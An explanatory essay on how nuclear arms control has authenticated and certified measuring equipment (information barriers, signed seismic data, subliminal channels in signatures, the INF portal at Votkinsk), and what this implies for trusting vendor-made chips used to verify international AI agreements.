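# Equipment authentication in nuclear arms control and what it teaches about trusting vendor-made AI verification chips

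## The two-sided problem of trusting a measuring instrument

Equipment authentication is the process by which an inspecting country gains confidence that a measuring instrument gives accurate readings and has no hidden function that would let a violation go undetected. Nuclear arms control has long needed it because inspections take place in the inspected country's factories, stores and weapons plants, and that country's staff may have built, installed or operated the instrument, or had unsupervised access to it between visits. The inspected country also takes a risk. It has to allow electronics into some of its most secret buildings for foreign inspectors, and a device that counts neutrons might also record or transmit information that the agreement doesn't cover.

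American specialists call the inspected party the *host* and the inspecting party the *monitor*. The host has the site and the objects, and the monitor judges from the measurements whether the host is keeping the agreement. Brotz (2019) points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that in a two-country treaty with mutual limits, each country is host at home and monitor abroad, but a multilateral treaty may include parties that monitor without ever being hosts.

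### A box with two lights

Suppose the host declares that a sealed container at a storage site holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. Checking such a declaration is fairly routine for spent reactor fuel or nuclear waste, because both parties can see everything the radiation detectors record. But readings from weapons material may be secret, so the two parties cannot both see all of them. Russia, for example, classified the isotopic composition of its plutonium, which a good gamma-ray detector reveals.

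The usual answer is to put the detectors and their computer in a closed box that releases only a single result. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe a generic version. A germanium detector measures gamma rays and a second detector counts neutrons. The electronics use these data to calculate a few properties of the item, such as its mass of plutonium and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and compare them with criteria the two parties negotiated in advance. The box shows a green light if the item passes and a red light if it fails. The inspectors see the light, but they may not see the data or touch the equipment.

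This arrangement is called an *information barrier*. It consists of the hardware, software and procedures that release only an agreed, non-secret result from a measurement of a secret object. In principle, the monitor may know everything about how the box processes its data without seeing any of the data.

When Kouzes and Fuller wrote, the United States was building a facility at Mayak, in Russia, to store up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons, and the two governments were negotiating over measurement systems of roughly this kind. By contrast, verification under the treaties then in force meant checking delivery vehicles, such as missiles, and counting warheads only indirectly (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017).

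The monitor's danger is that the instrument will show a green light when it should not. The host has a motive to present a hoax object, pass the test and secretly keep the real warhead or its plutonium. The monitor has very little to detect this with, because a coloured light looks the same whether an honest measurement or a rigged circuit switched it on. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well is just as effective at hiding any evidence that could confirm the declaration to the monitor.

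The host fears a leak, which can happen even without a hidden radio. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of counting time. If the box collects its radiation spectrum quickly, the source inside the container is probably strong, so an inspector with a watch learns something that the light did not show. Tolk would also have the host test the box for radio emissions, sound and stray high-frequency signals on its cables.

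### Authentication, certification and a confusion of terms

Each fear has its own process. *Authentication* of equipment is the monitor's. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), produced by a US government task force set up in 2000, lists four requirements for it: the system was designed to work correctly, it was built to that design, it functions as designed, and it contains no hidden feature that passes material inconsistent with the declaration. *Certification* is the host's process for gaining confidence that the instrument is safe to admit to its facility and will not reveal secrets.

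The host's and the monitor's checks have more in common than their opposed motives suggest. Brotz describes both as making sure that the equipment has the "agreed functionality and has no additional functionality". The host looks for additions such as a transmitter or memory that keeps data without power, while the monitor looks for additions such as a hidden switch that makes the equipment work correctly in tests but give false readings in use. For the same reason, MacArthur and colleagues want neither party to put a "black box" into the design, meaning any element that the other party does not fully understand.

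MacArthur and colleagues see an apparent asymmetry, because the host demands total confidence that no secret will escape, while under the official definition the monitor gets only "appropriate" confidence in the result. They think two things offset this. Most agreements are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position today will be a monitor on the other side's territory later. Either party can also veto the design, in which case nobody uses it. These points are reasonable, but they assume, as MacArthur and colleagues openly state, that both parties want the agreement to succeed. Reciprocity also doesn't restrain a host that will never be a monitor, or one whose partner has little worth inspecting.

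Institutions use the word "authentication" differently, which has caused some confusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has typically used it for establishing that data are valid, and "vulnerability assessment" for gaining assurance about equipment. Kouzes and colleagues note this difference, but themselves define vulnerability assessment as something the host typically does to protect its classified information. In Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015), "authentication" covers both equipment and data. Data authentication, in this sense, gives assurance that data came from the specified instrument in the designated period and that nobody altered them afterwards.

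Authenticating data and authenticating equipment should have separate names, because success at one is little evidence of success at the other. A cryptographic signature can show that a "pass" came from a particular box at ten past three and that nobody changed it on the way. But if someone rigged the box, the false result will still carry a valid signature.

### Who examines the box last

The two processes conflict over access. MacArthur and colleagues expect each party to insist on being the last to inspect the instrument privately before it measures a secret item, but only one party can be last.

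Suppose the monitor takes the box apart, finds nothing wrong and hands it over. The host then examines it for information leaks, and a host technician could swap a chip while doing so. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call certification a prime opportunity for tampering, since it may involve intrusive access with no inspector in the room. The monitor therefore wants to inspect the box again, but its technician could add a transmitter during that inspection, so the host would have to re-examine it too. More rounds of inspection do not help, because one side always inspects last and the other cannot be sure that the box was left unaltered.

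When the object being measured is secret, the host's need to protect it takes priority over the monitor's need to check the equipment. Kouzes and Fuller say that the monitor never has the last private access before a classified measurement. In Tolk's account of certification, only trusted personnel may be alone with the equipment once the host has certified it. Tolk also rules out removing a unit for laboratory examination after it has measured a warhead, because it might still hold traces of what it measured. The monitor therefore can't take the equipment home afterwards and dismantle it.

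That leaves the monitor dependent on what it learned earlier and on being able to tell whether anything has changed since. To detect changes, monitors rely largely on tamper-indicating enclosures, housings that show evidence if someone has opened them. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on these. Tolk thinks that effective seals and enclosures can keep the inspection of working systems to a minimum. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with the resources of a state, and time alone with the equipment, will get past most seals, locks and passwords undetected. They chose this as a cautious premise for designing a test and did not measure it. But if it is even roughly right, an intact seal is weak evidence that nobody tampered with a box during a month in the host's keeping.

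Vavrek and colleagues would instead let the monitor examine the instrument privately after the inspection. Before handing over the instrument, the monitor runs it through a secret random sequence of settings, such as detector voltage, gain and measuring time, and records the outputs. When the instrument comes back, the monitor repeats the sequence and compares the outputs. Radioactive decay is random, so even an unaltered instrument will not reproduce its earlier spectra exactly, and the comparison has to be statistical. For each of 1,024 energy channels, the monitor takes the difference between the old and new counts, squares it and divides by the sum of the two counts. The average over all channels should be close to 1 if nothing has changed, and well above 1 if the spectra differ by more than chance.

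In a demonstration with a sodium iodide detector and a small caesium-137 source, this method detected two kinds of software tampering. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code might delete itself before the second run, and suggest another run before the treaty measurement if the treaty allows one. The larger difficulty is that the host has to give the instrument back, which is plausible for a simple neutron counter but much less so for a box that has just measured a warhead.

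### Who supplies it

The difficulty of each side's task depends a good deal on who supplied the instrument. When the monitor supplies it, the monitor starts with a design it knows, and the host has to be convinced. MacArthur and colleagues put most IAEA inspections in this class. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, also let inspectors bring their own equipment. Under the conditions Vavrek and colleagues describe, the inspecting side had to send the equipment, or copies of it, for certification 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble the actual equipment in an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept it in a facility the host controlled between uses.

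Authentication under New START was limited. Inspectors checked that their neutron detectors responded to a calibration source, but did little or nothing to look for tampering in the counter's software. This was acceptable partly because the instrument only had to count neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain items on delivery systems were not nuclear.

When the host supplies the instrument, the monitor has to find out whether it can be trusted. Kouzes and Fuller considered this the most likely arrangement for sensitive items, because a host that builds the instrument has the best assurance about what it will reveal. The United States demonstrated such a system, with an information barrier, at Los Alamos in August 2000. MacArthur and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory, concede that the monitor often has very limited opportunity to authenticate a host-supplied instrument.

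They prefer joint development, in which both parties work on the design, cooperate as far as they can on building and testing, and each keep an identical reference copy. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer variant in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret data and the monitor provides the firmware, the low-level program that runs on it. The host can then be confident that the hardware has no way to send secrets out, and the monitor can be confident that the calculation is the agreed one. The design is a laboratory concept that no treaty has adopted.

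Buying a commercial product that neither government made does little to solve this problem. Under a rule in Brotz's 2019 paper, equipment counts as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it. If the host buys a detector from a catalogue and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the detector is host-supplied, regardless of who manufactured it, because the host could have tampered with it beforehand. The rule also applies to the monitor's own instruments. A counter that the monitor built and shipped, but then left unsealed in the host's storeroom, also counts as host-supplied.

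Buying on the open market can still be useful if the right party does it anonymously. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the purchaser acquires hardware and software anonymously so that an adversary cannot tell which units to alter. He extends this to compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, and would where possible buy enough of the critical chips at the start to last the entire inspection regime. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that a monitor could anonymously buy its own copy of a mass-market program and compare it with the one installed on site. These measures protect against tampering aimed at a particular customer, but they would not reveal a feature that the manufacturer had put into every unit it sold, since the anonymous copy would contain it too. Brotz's rule does not cover that case either, because it concerns who held the equipment last, and the manufacturer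 would have added the feature before selling it.

### The same question for AI chips

An agreement to limit the development of AI might depend on instruments of this sort. Inspectors would need to know something about what the other side's data centres are computing, and several proposals would have them learn it from specialised chips or from devices attached to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes the use of trusted, secured chips to test whether declared models, data and code have the required properties, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses giving each chip a unique identity, perhaps secured by a private cryptographic key. But the company that designs the chip is subject to one party's laws, which could impose requirements on the chip. For example, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker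 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a bill before the US Congress in November 2026 would require a means of tracking where advanced AI chips are, to prevent their smuggling to China. If China and the United States agreed to verify each other's data centres with chips from an American company, China would have two concerns. As host, it would have to wonder whether the chips sent Washington more information than the agreement allowed. As monitor, it would have to wonder whether the same chips, installed in an American data centre, would report a violation by the government whose laws bind their designer. A signed statement from the chip about its own software would not resolve either concern.

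## Seismic stations on the other side's soil: signed data that the host can read

In the 1970s, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, arms control specialists began working out what a signed report from an instrument can establish. Seismometers can detect underground explosions from abroad, but a distant station may not be able to distinguish a small explosion, or one muffled by a large cavity, from the earth's natural noise. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a complete ban calls for stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. Some would therefore have to be inside the Soviet Union.

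In the test ban talks, the United States, with British support, insisted on seismic stations on the other side's soil. *CTB Negotiations*, a confidential British draft paper from the time, describes the proposed "National Seismic Stations", each with a seismometer set against firm rock in a deep, narrow borehole. In October 1978 the United States proposed ten of them on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union replied that a three-year treaty needed none, but that it would accept ten if the obligations were equal. The talks stopped in 1980 without a treaty, so the stations never monitored a test ban. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed and built the equipment, and set up a trial network in 1981 and 1982 to see how it held up over time, as the laboratory's *Sandia's FACT Site* recounts.

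Such a station would run unattended, powered by two 2,000-litre propane tanks that lasted about a year. The monitor had to be sure that the host wasn't replacing the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground, while the host needed to know that the foreign electronics in its bedrock were sending only seismic readings. Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, called these requirements together *message authentication without secrecy*, meaning that the monitor must be able to tell that each message is genuine and the host must be able to read all of it.

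### From encryption to signatures

The obvious way to authenticate the data is to encrypt all of it. The package and the monitor share a secret key, and the monitor recognises a genuine message because it shows an expected pattern when decrypted. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros, with all 64 bits encrypted together. A forger without the key can do no better than send 64 random bits. The chance that these decrypt to a string ending in 16 zeros is 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 65,536.

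Encrypting the data with a key shared by the station and the monitor stops the host from forging it, but the host cannot read what is leaving its territory. Giving the host the key would be worse, because anyone who can decrypt a message with a shared key can also make one. As a compromise, the monitor could give the host each key just after the message that used it. Simmons pointed out that the host must then trust the other side until the key arrives, which may be too great a risk if the message is long. The method also would not persuade a third country, because the monitor holds the same key as the station and could have written an incriminating record itself.

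The National Seismic Station transmitted its data unencrypted, with a short authentication word for each one-second block. A circuit in the borehole computed the word from the block's readings and a stored secret key. The monitor also had the key, so it could repeat the calculation and compare the results. The host could read the data immediately but, without the key, could not compute the right word for a false record.

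Sandia National Laboratories put the circuit down the hole near the seismometers, with a shield to stop anyone probing it for the keys. If someone tried to raise the assembly, the circuit destroyed them. It also changed keys automatically, and stored enough to last several years. (Sandia used signal authentication too in a surveillance camera that it developed for the IAEA.)

An appended code protects the monitor well against the host but gives the host no protection against the monitor. The monitor can calculate a valid authentication word for any record it invents, so a third country still has no reason to take the monitor's side in a dispute. The host also has to trust the authentication words, because without the key it cannot tell whether a word was calculated honestly or is a short coded message.

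Public-key cryptography, introduced in 1976, removes the need for both ends to hold the same secret. The package signs each block of data with a private key that stays inside it. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but cannot in practice work out the private key from it. The host can have the public key from the start, so it can check each message before letting it leave the country. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990) describes a version in which the package sends its signed data to both superpowers and perhaps to a United Nations site. All of them can read and verify the data, and the host cannot forge it.

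Whether a third country should believe the data depends on who might know the private key. If the monitor built the package and kept a copy of the key, it can forge data as easily as before. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, adds that a party could disown a genuine record by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and that the signature was forged. To address both problems, the designers had the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them. This works only if the circuit that generates the keys has not been rigged. Anderson notes that if one side builds the equipment, the other will suspect hidden functions, and that designers proposed letting one party dismantle a sample of the units.

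Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) goes further by linking two or more separate authentication channels in a chain, so that each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". No data are ever secret from anyone. An undetectable forgery would require all the parties to conspire, including the one it was meant to deceive. An outside arbiter can therefore accept the record without deciding which government is more honest.

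Later work gives the host a more active role. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that uses both secret and public keys and is intended for a set of arms control tools. It checks that readings come from genuine sensors, signs them and passes them to the host. The host reviews them, removes anything it is not allowed to release, and forwards the rest to the monitor, who can still confirm that it is authentic.

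### Ten bits to find a missile

A host that can read every message is still not fully protected, as Simmons discovered when the United States was considering hosting Soviet sensors. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons 1998) describes the plan, which American officials were weighing in 1978. It would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Anderson puts the number of missiles at 100. Trucks would move the missiles around at random, and an observer could not tell a loaded truck from an empty one, so a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign a one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American facility. The Soviet Union would accept only signatures that the United States could not forge.

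The danger was that the package could send more than that one bit. Ten hidden bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, enough to single out one in 1,000. The package would need only a stored number that Moscow could match to its location. Even two hidden bits would narrow the search to 250 silos, and five such answers from the same package would supply all ten bits. Simmons wrote in 1998 that the early methods could hide only a couple of bits, but that the most popular signature schemes could by then potentially hide a couple of hundred. At that rate, five signatures could hold the 1,000 bits needed to list all 100 occupied silos at ten bits each.

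Simmons named such a hidden path a *subliminal channel*. It hides information in the choice among valid versions of the same message. In the simplest version, the monitor tells the host that the package has one private key, but it has two. A message signed with either key decrypts to the same text under the public key, so the host finds exactly what it expected. The package signs with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The monitor knows both private keys, so it can encrypt the text with each and see which result matches the signed message.

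Many later signature schemes make this easier, because the signer picks a fresh random number for every signature. Simmons showed in 1985 how to replace that number with a message, using a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The method works even with numbers small enough to check by hand. Everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. The package's private key is 3, so its public key is 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23.

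Suppose the package has to sign the message 8. It should choose a random number *r* that shares no factor with 22, but the monitor has rigged it to use 7, the number the monitor wants to smuggle out.

- The first part of the signature is the remainder of 5⁷ after division by 23, which is 17.
- The second part is the number *y* that satisfies 8 = 3 × 17 + 7*y*, where both sides need only leave the same remainder after division by 22. This gives *y* = 19.
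- The host checks that 10¹⁷ × 17¹⁹ leaves the same remainder after division by 23 as 5⁸ does. Both leave 16, so the signature is valid.
- The monitor, who knows the private key, solves 8 = 3 × 17 + 19*r* in the same way and recovers *r* = 7.

Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, so the host cannot work out *r* or tell that it was not random. Detecting the channel is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. A mathematician broke the signature scheme underlying Simmons's other example in the week after Simmons presented it, but the principle did not depend on that scheme.

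In ElGamal's scheme, the recipient needs the private key to read the hidden message. Anderson describes a cruder method that does not require it. The two ends agree which bits of the signature will hold the message, and the package tries random numbers until those bits match it. For ten bits this takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is trivial for a modern chip.

The history is less certain than the mathematics, and accounts differ on how serious the flaw was in 1978. Anderson thinks it could have caused the scheme to fail disastrously. ScienceBlogs (2018), retelling Simmons's account, reports that the US National Security Agency accepted that his method worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. It also reports that the plan ended because of cost, not the flaw. The same article includes a reader's doubt that the missiles were Minutemen, since the better-known proposal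 for shuffling missiles among shelters concerned a later missile, the MX.

Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme with no random number, such as RSA, in which the message and the key fully determine the signature. That would have suited the silos, because a one-bit answer leaves no room for a hidden message. It suits a seismic station less well, because the station sends about 100 million bits a day and the last digits of each reading are largely noise. A rigged package could hide a coded message in those digits before signing them, and the host could not independently check what the digits should have been. The host has to examine the package itself to rule this out, because reading the output will not reveal the message. Devices that tap a data centre's network traffic raise the same problem.

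### The International Monitoring System

Governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but its monitoring network, the International Monitoring System, is operating. The network checks the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive debris. The treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories, and the test ban organisation had approved more than 300 of them by 2025.

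The network reverses the arrangement Sandia had planned for the Soviet Union. Under the treaty, the state that hosts a station, or otherwise takes responsibility for it, owns and operates it. Nearly all of these stations are therefore host-supplied, under the rule that whoever last had sole control of an instrument counts as its supplier. The other member states act as the monitor through the organisation's data centre in Vienna.

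A shared secret key would work badly with so many monitors, because any state that could check a record could also forge one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia paper, therefore recommends public-key authentication for multilateral treaties and its use at all critical stations. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos recommends that stations sign their data and that the organisation sign its commands to them. Otherwise an outsider could send a false command, such as one to recalibrate a sensor. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reports a 1999 trial of signed data and signed commands on an air sampler. During the trial, the data centre also remotely commanded the station to replace its key pair.

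To detect tampering, stations carry intrusion sensors and transmit information about the equipment's condition along with the measurements. Draelos also advised protecting the sensors themselves against tampering and keeping recent data at the station. If the connection fails, the station can send the missing data later, which makes it harder to pass off a deliberate gap as a breakdown.

The organisation calls its approval of a station "certification", which is unrelated to the host's check that an instrument will not reveal secrets. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, describe how it worked for American stations in about 2000. The operator first assembled a file on the site, with details ranging from who owned the land to how the station signed its data. Sandia then tested the components by running each sensor beside a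 calibrated one, feeding the digitiser a known voltage, and checking the digitiser's clock against satellite time. Some stations had to run for at least three months. After Sandia made a rehearsal visit, a team from the organisation came to the site and ran tests of its own choosing. The team then sent the United States a list of corrections to make before approval.

Authentication was difficult in practice, partly because operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications, according to Herrington and colleagues. The researchers developed their own software to verify signatures and manage keys, and reviewed the security of the signing equipment's software.

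These checks thoroughly test whether a station meets its specification, but they are much weaker as equipment authentication. For an American station, a US government laboratory did most of the testing, including the software review. The visiting team could see whether the station recovered from a power failure and signed its data correctly. A station with a hidden switch that altered the readings on a chosen day would have passed all of these checks.

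The network can tolerate this weakness because it doesn't rely on any single station. A sizeable explosion shakes seismometers in many countries, so a host that falsified its own record would have to explain why its neighbours' stations disagreed. Earthquakes also provide test signals that no government controls, so other states can notice a station that responds badly to them. Both protections are weakest for very small explosions, which only the nearest stations might record. Detecting those explosions was the reason for putting stations inside the host's borders.

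### What a valid signature leaves open

In his 1988 paper, Simmons claims to offer a "complete technical solution" for trustworthy verification, but he assumes that a suitable measuring system already exists and that the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data.

That assumption excludes the possibility that the instrument has been rigged. The host could tamper with the cable or the digitiser between the seismometer and the signing circuit, which signs whatever digits reach it. Because the host knows when it will conduct a test, it could leave the station working correctly through years of earthquakes and inspections, then feed the signing circuit simulated readings of quiet ground for the few minutes around the test.

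## Votkinsk and Magna: admitting the inspector's equipment to a missile factory

Less than ten years after the test ban talks stopped, American inspectors were running their own electronics at the gate of a Soviet missile factory. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country keep a permanent post outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made stages for the Pershing II missile.

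At both posts the inspecting country supplied and ran the main monitoring equipment. The United States had fairly little reason to doubt its readings at Votkinsk, because its own people had chosen the machines and sat beside them day and night. The Soviet Union had the harder task of satisfying itself that foreign cameras, computers and eventually a powerful X-ray machine would do only what the treaty allowed. Votkinsk is therefore mainly a case of certification, which is the host's process, and only to a small extent one of equipment authentication.

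### Telling two missiles apart

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a two-stage missile the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile the treaty permitted. A finished missile left the factory in a closed launch canister inside a railcar, so an inspector at the gate could not see which type it was.

Inspection was easier because only one rail line and one road led out of the factory. The two governments set out the procedure in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed on 21 December 1989 and hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Railcars and lorry cargo sections shorter than 14 metres could leave after an automatic measurement. For anything longer, the host had to declare at least 30 minutes in advance whether the shipment held a missile as large and heavy as an SS-20. The inspectors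 then looked inside, and if the host had declared such a missile, they also measured and X-rayed its canister. They could have the host open the end of a canister a limited number of times a year.

Most of the equipment was ordinary. Wire loops in the ground sensed vehicles, rows of infrared beams measured them, cameras filmed them, and the inspectors controlled traffic lights and barriers from a small building full of computers. The Americans were using this equipment by June 1989, according to the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, available online from the Federation of American Scientists. But the US government would not consider the post fully operational until it also had CargoScan, the X-ray system.

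CargoScan used an accelerator to produce X-rays of up to 9 million electronvolts, in a beam about a centimetre wide at the railcar. A cable mechanism pulled the car slowly past the beam while detectors on the far side built up an image. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a cargo scanner at the port of Tacoma, Washington, as a direct descendant of the Votkinsk machine.

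The inspectors needed to see only the missile's second stage. They had to distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20, not identify an unknown object, and the two missiles' second stages had different dimensions. If the stage in the canister had the length and diameter of an SS-25's, the missile was not an SS-20.

The Memorandum therefore kept the image very small. It could cover the 307 centimetres of the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. At the agreed speeds, a railcar moved that far in roughly 20 seconds. The image consisted of two strips, one along the top of the missile and one along the bottom, each starting 69.5 centimetres from the centre line and ending at the outer surface of the canister. The strips had to show four points, two at each end of the stage, where the curve of the motor casing crossed their inner edges. Inspectors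 could measure the stage's length from these points and its diameter from the outer edges of the casing, without seeing the core of the motor.

### How the host kept the X-ray within its limits

The Soviet side did not have to rely on American software to keep the scans within these limits. Before each scan, its staff marked the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off. They also supplied the data used to set the detectors' height and could shield the parts of the missile that the Americans were not supposed to image.

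They then placed small radiation detectors on the side of the railcar facing the X-ray source, some inside the permitted zone and some outside it. Both sides kept these detectors in a tamper-resistant container under joint control. Before a scan, they set all the detectors to zero and exposed two, picked at random, to a known dose to check the calibration. After the scan, both sides read the detectors. If the beam had strayed outside the permitted zone, the Americans had to erase the image from the machine's memory while Soviet escorts watched, and then scan again.

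The Americans had to tell the host before switching the machine on, even for a test. The host could measure the beam's power with its own instruments and confirm when it went on and off. These precautions were strong because they did not depend on the machine. For example, a radiation detector on the side of a railcar records where the beam fell, regardless of what the computer reports.

Giving the host so much control over the settings could also have let it cheat, for example by putting the markers in the wrong place. The four points protected the monitor against this, because the inspectors could pull the railcar back and repeat the scan if the points were missing from the image.

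The Memorandum also covered breakdowns, which could have favoured either side. If the Americans could not repair a faulty machine within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, so they could not use unreliable equipment to hold up Soviet missile production. But if the Soviets had caused the fault, the railcar had to stay until the machine worked again, so they could not avoid a scan by sabotaging the machine.

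### Getting a machine through the gate

An annex to the Memorandum limited what equipment the inspectors could bring to Votkinsk. It lists each item, mostly with the manufacturer and model number, and includes the printers, disk drives and intercom as well as the accelerator and infrared sensors. A replacement needed the host's agreement and had to have a similar purpose and characteristics, but it did not require a formal amendment.

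Each shipment of equipment for the posts went through the same steps:

- At least ten days before delivery, the monitor gave the host an inventory that matched each item to the agreed list and showed where the major items would go.
- The host examined the cargo at the airport or at the site. The monitor's inspectors could be present.
- After an examination at the airport, the monitor repacked the cargo and both sides sealed it. The monitor could watch the crates each time they moved from one vehicle to another.
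- At the factory, both sides checked the seals, and the inspectors opened the crates in front of the host's escorts.
- Both sides signed a joint inventory, and only then could installation begin.

The double seals served both processes. The host's seal showed that the monitor had added nothing after the examination, and the monitor's seal showed that the host had altered nothing in transit.

The host's rights continued after delivery. Its staff could watch the installation, testing and operation of the equipment, and the inspectors had to hand over the drawings and manuals that they themselves used, along with any later changes. If anyone established, at any stage, that a device "can perform, or does perform, functions unconnected with the inspection requirements", it had to leave the country. Under this rule the host did not need to catch a device spying, because the ability to do something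 else was enough. (China's internet regulator had a similar fear in 2025, when it questioned the American company Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip.)

The rule worked best for simple devices. Inspectors who walked the perimeter could carry only radios that had no parts for operating on any frequency but the agreed one, and the host could examine the radios at any time. Until such radios were available, the inspectors had to borrow the host's. The American list also contained several desktop computers, which are much harder to judge because they can perform almost any function. The Soviet Union could tolerate them partly because they sat in a building outside the factory and received data only from agreed sensors. The two sides had even agreed on the cameras' field of view.

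The Memorandum also covered a neutron detector for inspections at missile bases, where the Americans again had to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25 without opening every canister. The United States had to bring three detectors. The Soviet side chose one to buy and had 30 days to decide whether to allow that type. It could partly dismantle the other two with Americans present, who could then check that the instruments still worked. Between inspections, the detectors stayed at the point of entry in containers with the monitor's locks and seals, inside a store that neither side could open alone.

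To set benchmark readings for each missile type, the two sides first measured two SS-20s and two SS-25s in their canisters. The inspectors picked these from nine of each type and had one canister of each type opened to confirm what was inside. At a base, a canister passed if every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark. If any reading fell outside that range, the host had to open the canister. Even when every canister passed, the inspectors chose one for the host to open. This gave them a direct check on the detector at every such inspection, which they never had with the seismic stations.

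### The Soviet post at Magna

At Magna the roles were reversed, and the Soviets were the inspectors. According to the official history, their monitoring building arrived by air in late July 1988 as four prefabricated modules, along with two booths for the plant's other exits. American officials inspected the buildings at the airport before sending them on to the site. By mid-October the Soviet inspectors were watching the traffic from their own building.

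Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Hercules plant. For the first months, the Soviet inspectors worked by eye and with a tape measure and a measuring rod. They later used equipment that included television cameras, infrared sensors, and magnetic sensors that detected passing vehicles. The Memorandum lists this later equipment in the same way as the American equipment.

Both countries' lists include the Model 500B, a heavy-duty portable scale made by the American company General Electrodynamics, so Soviet inspectors could use a commercial American product to check on the United States. A scale is fairly safe to buy from the other side because anyone with a known weight can test it. The rules let the host run such a test on the inspectors' scales before a weighing, using its own reference load.

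The Soviet Union had the right to install an X-ray machine at Magna but did not. Instead, the United States let the inspectors view and measure every missile stage above an agreed size that left the plant, and so avoided having to certify a machine. Either side could end this arrangement, and the Soviet Union would then have at least nine months to install a scanner. If it had installed one, the United States could have demanded a description of the features that stopped the scanner from imaging excluded parts, and the scanner's resolution could not have been finer than 10 millimetres.

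### The dispute of February and March 1990

Even after the two sides agreed on the list of equipment, Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, and then the equipment and its operating procedures, before any scanning could begin at Votkinsk. The Americans installed the last component, the X-ray source, in January 1990, then tested the system and declared it ready.

According to the official history, Soviet officials objected in late February to storing data on magnetic tape, to the procedures for joint operation and to the X-ray safety arrangements. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point, citing the treaty and the new Memorandum, but they did not accept his answers. Lifflander (2015), one of the American inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times, that the Soviet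 officials also worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the image might reveal design details.

The Soviets objected to magnetic tape even though the Memorandum already listed tape drives by model and provided for permanent storage of the images at the portal. They had therefore accepted that the drives would be there, but they seem to have been less sure about what would happen to the recordings, which a list of hardware could not settle.

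On 1 March the factory announced that a railcar with a missile was leaving. The Americans measured it by hand, confirmed that it held a missile and asked for a scan. The Soviet officials refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready. Both sides then agreed to move the railcar into an inspection building in the American compound, where it stayed for eight days under joint watch. Lifflander reports that the factory's customer, the Soviet defence ministry, charged it $27,000 in fines for late delivery.

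On 9 March the plant's officials announced that the railcar would leave at once and that others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union was denying the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the host to open the canister. The host opened it, and the inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more railcars with missiles left later that day over American objections, after a manual inspection but no scans.

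US Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days discussing the procedures and technical questions with the people who ran the site. They agreed on "technical and operational steps" that met the Soviet concerns, and by the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars.

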